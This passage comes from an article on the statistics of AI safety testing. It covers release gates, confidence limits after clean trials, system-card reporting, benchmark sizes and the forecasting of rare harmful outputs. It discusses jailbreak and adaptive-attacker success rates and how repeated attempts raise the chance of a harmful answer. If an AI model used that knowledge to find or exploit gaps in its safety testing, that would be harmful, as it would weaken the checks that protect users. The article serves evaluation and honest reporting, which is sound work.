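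The next table gives the chance of release for four models, under this gate and under the two three-trial rules that judge each case.

| Model | All-pass, three trials | Majority, three trials | Two-tier gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases fail 1% of the time, severe cases never | 38% | 99% | 96% |
| One ordinary case fails 10% of the time, the rest never | 73% | 97% | 4% |
| One severe case fails 1% of the time, the rest never | 97% | >99.9% | 5% |
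| One severe case fails 0.1% of the time, the rest never | 99.7% | >99.9% | 74% |

The two-tier gate nearly always releases the first model and nearly always blocks the next two. The fourth remains a problem because catching a severe case that fails one time in 1,000 would take 2,995 trials of that case, or almost 24,000 for all eight.

Before testing, the developer should write down which cases are severe, the number of trials, the limits and what counts as a fault in the test. Moving a case to the ordinary group after it fails would defeat the purpose of having two groups.

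### Is this too expensive?

If every ordinary case fails 1% of the time, the gate needs about 4,300 responses on average, 36 times as many as three trials per case. If they fail 0.1% of the time, it needs about 3,600. A bad model usually needs far fewer responses, because the first confirmed failure in a severe case ends the test. A severe case that fails 10% of the time needs only about ten trials to produce a failure.

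These numbers are modest for short text requests. At an assumed price of $15 per million output tokens and 500 tokens per response, 4,300 responses cost about $32, plus the cost of the judge. A company about to release a model to the public can afford a few thousand responses. The studies by Larsen and by Angell and colleagues each used far more.

Human review is the larger expense. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe responses would produce about 86 false flags in 4,300, including about 48 among the severe cases. If no one reviewed those 48, the gate would block almost every model. Reading all 86 takes about three hours at two minutes each. A judge that catches only 90% of failures also raises the number of clean trials needed to rule out a 1% failure rate from 299 to 332.

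The objection is stronger for agents, where one trial can take hours and use many model calls. Stopping early and carefully choosing fewer cases both help. A developer who can run only 120 trials could run four severe cases 29 times each and rule out a 10% failure rate for each, or run two cases 59 times each and rule out 5%. Either way, the developer would need a different safeguard for the other cases, such as a filter or limited access.

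## What may a developer claim after a model passes?

A developer who releases a model usually publishes a summary of its safety tests, and that summary can easily claim more than the counts support. Suppose the model in the running example passes all 120 trials, three for each of 40 harmful requests. "The model refuses harmful requests" goes well beyond that result. With 95% confidence, the developer can say only that the failure rate is no higher than these limits:

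| Failure rate | 95% upper limit after 120 clean trials |
|---|---|
| Average over these 40 requests | 2.5% |
| Average over a larger set from which the testers drew the 40 at random | 7.2% |
| Worst of the 40 requests | 63% |

The 2.5% limit follows from the rule of three. It holds even if some requests fail more often than others, because for a given average failure rate, a clean result is most likely when every request has the same failure probability. The 7.2% limit comes from counting the test as only 40 independent trials, to allow for the possibility that each request either always fails or never does. The 63% limit is based on only the three trials of a single request. The same 120 passes support all three limits, so a developer has to state which failure rate a claim is about.

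### What system cards report

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Attacker models wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models, and half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data.

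Reporting the intervals is good practice, but the card's text on refusals and jailbreaks doesn't state the temperature or the number of responses per prompt. Without that number, readers can't tell whether an interval treats repeated answers as independent. OpenAI says it tests the model without production safeguards to make sure that its underlying behaviour meets a "safety bar", but the text gives no minimum score for release.

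OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers, who change their approach after each answer, come closer to measuring what a developer needs to know about severe harms. The score depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, which is the all-pass rule applied to attacks. OpenAI also warns in the card that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts don't represent average traffic, and that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

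In a separate account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sampling noise couldn't easily explain a gap that wide, even if the test had only 40 prompts. But the precision of the 91.5% figure depends on the number of prompts. The 95% interval would run from about 87% to 95% with 200 independent prompts, and from about 90% to 93% with 2,000.

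A margin of error also needs a definition. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points, on requests that broke its rules. That margin corresponds to about 5,600 independent responses if it is a 95% interval, but about 1,500 if it is one standard error.

Anthropic also reported some results only in words in its 2026 summaries. In July, it wrote that Claude Opus 5 "maintained high harmless response rates" on single harmful requests. That wording can't support a numerical claim without the detailed results. But in September, Anthropic referred to error bars when it compared the accuracy of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 on factual questions. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026), a review of statistical methods for testing language models, describes their adoption as uneven.

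Older reports seem to have disclosed less. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs reviewed nine public reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025. Kaur found only one harm rate given with the exact numbers of failures and trials, and found no measure of how strongly the responses were correlated in any of the nine reports. Kaur calls this review preliminary.

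Even exact numbers can leave the failure rate unclear. According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2 reported four failures among 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that fail. But the testers had sampled five responses per prompt at temperature 1, 1,640 in all, and the card didn't report how many of those responses failed. Users would want to know the share of responses that failed, because responses are what they receive. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one response failed, that share could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

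### Faults that make results hard to compare

Academic papers on jailbreaks have similar problems. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that common test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some papers use subsets of as few as 40. Papers often explain the choice of subset poorly or not at all. Even if a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, 75 successful attacks on 150 prompts give a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58% for the attack success rate.

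Beyer and colleagues also criticise papers that test only with greedy decoding, never check the judge's labels by hand, or mix results from single attempts with results from many. An attack that has a 5% chance of working on each independent attempt has about a 40% chance of working at least once in ten. If one paper reports the 5% as its success rate and another reports the 40%, a reader who compares them would wrongly conclude that the second model is much less safe.

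A published failure rate needs its settings beside it, because software details also affect the result. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several setups that a careful researcher might choose. With a system message, the attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of prompts, depending on the prompt template, the number format and the characters the attack could use. Without a system message, it succeeded on 47%. Some of the smaller differences may be chance.

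The researchers accept that full tests can be too expensive for academics and that small tests can still show that an idea works. In those cases, they ask for consistent, documented subsets.

### How far a clean result should move an opinion

A confidence limit gives the failure rates that a clean result makes implausible. Kaur instead asks how much the result should change a reader's belief about two particular rates, a worrying rate $p$ and a lower, acceptable rate $rp$, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. The comparison uses the same likelihood ratio as Wald's sequential test, which for $n$ clean trials is:

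$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

The odds of the worrying rate after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda$ is 1, the test provided no evidence for either rate, and if $\Lambda$ is near 0, it provided strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

Three clean trials on one case are $(0.90/0.99)^3$, or about 0.75, times as likely if the failure rate is 10% as if it is 1%. A reader who initially thought the two rates equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the 10% rate only from 50% to 43%. If every case has the same failure probability, all 120 clean trials together reduce the odds of 10% against 1% by a factor of more than 90,000, but they reduce the odds of 1% against 0.5% by less than half. The strength of the evidence from a clean result therefore depends on which two rates are compared.

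To get the ratio down to a chosen threshold $\tau$, the developer needs:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln[(1-p)/(1-rp)]}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{p(1-r)}$$

Kaur sets $r$ to 0.5, so the test has to distinguish a rate from half that rate. The table gives the number of clean trials required.

| Reduction in the odds of the worrying rate | Worrying rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times ($\tau=0.5$) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
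| 10 times ($\tau=0.1$) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times ($\tau=0.01$) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A run of 299 clean trials rules out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, but it may still leave a reader doubtful. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 299 trials in 5% of tests, and one that fails 0.5% of the time would pass them all in only 22%, so the result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 4.5. Favouring the lower rate by a factor of 10 would take 458 clean trials, or 255 if the acceptable rate is 0.1% instead of 0.5%.

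The threshold depends on what the developer stands to lose. Kaur divides the cost of releasing an unsafe model by the cost of an unnecessary delay to get a loss ratio $L$, and sets:

$$\tau=\frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

Here $O_0$ is the odds, before the test, that the model has the worrying rate. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the odds are even, $\tau$ is 0.01 and the last row of the table applies. This calculation makes the reasoning explicit, but people can disagree greatly about both the odds and how much worse an unsafe release is than a delay. A developer eager to release could choose convenient values, so an outside reader should be able to see them.

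### Where testing runs out

Turning the sample-size formula around gives the lowest worrying rate that a test of limited size can address:

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

With $r=0.5$ and at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can halve the odds that the model fails at the worrying rate only if that rate is at least 0.0014%, or about one failure in 72,000 responses. With the running example's 120 trials, the rate must be at least about 1.1%. Below 0.0014%, a clean result from any feasible test is weak evidence, and Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for larger tests and rely on other kinds of evidence.

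The limit of 100,000 trials is Kaur's assumption. At the price assumed in the previous section, 100,000 short responses would cost about $750 before judging, and Angell and colleagues sampled more than three million. So a developer can go well below 0.0014% for a few fixed requests. Kaur's limit is more convincing when the requests must all be different, because finding 100,000 independent and realistic ones is much harder. A more sensitive judge can also help. Counting partial answers as failures, for example, makes failures more common and so easier to find, but the claim then covers a broader kind of failure.

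### Can a clean sheet outweigh a failure?

Kaur's most surprising conclusion is that a clean result can provide more evidence than a single harmful answer. For exactly one failure in $n$ trials, the likelihood ratio is:

$$\Lambda_1=\frac1r\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n-1}$$

The next table compares the two results for a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. It sets each worrying rate against half that rate, and a number below 1 means the evidence supports the lower rate more than the higher one.

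| Worrying rate | No failures multiply its odds by | One failure multiplies its odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.2% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

At 1%, a result with no failures provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, measured by the logarithm of the ratio. Kaur puts the point where the two are equal at about 0.13% for this test. Below that, failures are so rare that seeing none is weak evidence, while seeing one nearly doubles the odds of the worrying rate.

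"Outweigh" is misleading for most of this range, however. A model that fails 1% of the time would produce about five failures in 520 responses, so observing only one also suggests that the true rate is lower. Above about 0.27%, zero failures and one failure are both evidence for the safer rate. "Outweigh" is accurate only between 0.13% and 0.27%, where one failure is evidence for the higher rate, but weaker evidence than zero failures would be for the safer one.

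The comparison also assumes that half the worrying rate is acceptable, so it doesn't apply to severe harms for which the developer tolerates no confirmed failure.

### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight published test suites, using assumed failure rates. Only the number of prompts varied between suites, so the audit measures the suites' size, not the quality of their prompts. This table covers five of the eight and gives the chance that a model with a given failure rate would produce no failures.

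| Suite | Prompts | Clean result at a 1% failure rate | Clean result at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | <0.1% | 12.2% |

Seven of the eight suites have enough prompts that a model with a 1% failure rate would be wrongly cleared less than 5% of the time. None has the 2,995 prompts needed to do the same for a 0.1% failure rate.

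Showing that one model is safer than another is harder than showing that a single model's failure rate is low. The chance of detecting a fall in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 14.9% with XSTest to 59.3% with SafetyBench, and reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. A developer whose new model has no failures on AdvBench may therefore be able to claim that its failure rate is below 1% on such prompts, but not that it is safer than a model that fails 0.5% of the time.

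Kaur acknowledges that the suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. A perfect score on either suite would be poor evidence that a model refuses requests for dangerous help, however many prompts it contained.

### Independent trials and representative requests

All these numbers depend on the trials being independent, but many benchmark prompts share a template. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would give about as much information as 153 independent prompts. Kaur warns that putting this smaller number into the binomial formula gives only a rough correction, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.

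When a human expert or another model tries to get the tested model to behave unsafely through a long conversation, the whole conversation counts as one trial, even if it has 100 messages, because each message depends on the last answer. An independent second trial would start a new conversation with a different person or random seed.

One skilled attack can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. If an attack that would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. To get the same reduction from fixed prompts, the model would have to pass roughly 4,400 of them, assuming an unsafe model fails each prompt 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.05%. If the attack would break 85% of acceptable models too, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur therefore asks developers to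 test their attacks on a reference model known to be unsafe, and to estimate how often the same attacks break an acceptable one.

The numbers are also valid only if the tested requests represent those the claim covers. To check this, Kaur measured how closely AdvBench and HarmBench prompts resembled 9,089 real user messages. On a scale where identical texts score 1, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and 0.06 against the real messages.

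This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, as expected for collections of attacks. They may still represent real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of those to check them against. Until one exists, a developer should name the requests it tested rather than give a failure rate for "harmful requests" in general.

### What many attempts do to a small failure rate

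If a request gets a harmful answer 1% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The table shows how this chance grows with the number of attempts.

| Failure probability | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | >99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

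A test with no failures is weak evidence about long-term use. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after such a test is the rate at which 95% of tests of that size would have at least one failure. So after 299 clean trials, a developer still can't rule out a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next 299 uses. To claim with 95% confidence that someone who sends one request 100 times has at most a 5% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, the developer would need about 5,840 clean trials of that request.

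Attackers may also reword their requests after each refusal, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed, while filters and account bans can make them less likely to. The table accounts for neither effect, so a claim about repeated attempts should state what the attacker can change and which safeguards are active.

### Forecasting failures that no test has found

After deployment, people also send requests that weren't in the test, and the most dangerous one may be among them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of requests to try to predict the highest failure probability among a much larger number of future requests. They estimate each sampled request's failure probability, even when it's tiny, and measure how the highest probabilities grow as the sample gets larger.

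They convert each failure probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

A higher score means a higher failure probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If one request in $n$ has a score of at least $\psi_n$, then for large $n$:

$$\ln(1/n)=a\psi_n+b$$

The researchers fit the straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger $n$. Suppose one request in 100 fails at least 0.1% of the time and one in 1,000 fails at least 0.3% of the time. A line through those two points predicts that one in 10,000 fails at least 0.8% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 1.6%.

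To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, a failure meant that the tested model produced one specific harmful sentence. They could calculate that sentence's probability from the tested model's token probabilities, without sampling. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

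The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when 900 requests were used to predict 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

A smaller experiment came closer to an ordinary safety test. The researchers sampled 100 responses per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 for substances where failures were rare, and counted a response as a failure if it contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts of the highest failure probability were off by 17 percentage points on average. They correctly predicted when it would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

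Forecasting adds information that pass and fail counts leave out. Two models might both pass every trial, even though one has several requests that fail 0.5% of the time and the other has none that fail more than 0.001% of the time. Their forecasts would differ. Forecasting can also predict the combined risk from many different requests, which Jones and colleagues found can be high even when no single request fails often.

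Three trials per case can't provide the data this forecast needs. A case that passes all three has an observed failure rate of zero, which makes its score minus infinity, so a developer can't fit a line to 40 such cases. The developer needs either the model's token probabilities or hundreds of responses per request. The method also assumes that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones, and its original tests didn't reach the scale of billions of requests. A developer who publishes such a forecast should report the method's past errors and keep the forecast separate from the confidence limit, which has a known error rate if its assumptions hold.

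### Wording the claim

Kaur proposes a reporting template with more than 20 entries for each type of harm, including the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between those responses. Most entries take little work to fill in because the developer already has the data. A short public claim can't include every entry, but it should let a reader work out the counts and see which failure rate the interval describes.

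If a model passes the gate despite some failures, the developer's claim should include those failures and say which requests produced them. With one failure in 120 trials, the 2.5% limit for the 40 requests rises to 3.9%, and the 7.2% limit for a larger set rises to 11%.

For the clean result at the start of this section, a justified claim could read:

> On 5 October 2026, we sent release candidate 4 the 40 harmful requests in our published English list, three times each. Each trial was a new conversation at temperature 1, with the production system prompt and no external filters. We counted any harmful help, including a partial answer, as a failure. Our automated judge, whose version and measured error rates we list in the appendix, found no failures in 120 responses. Two staff members read every response and agreed. We ran this test once and excluded no results. If the trials were independent,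 the one-sided 95% interval is 0 to 2.5% for the average failure rate on these requests and 0 to 63% for the worst single request. We chose the requests by hand, so these figures do not cover other requests, wordings or languages. They also do not show that the model would keep refusing someone who asked many times.
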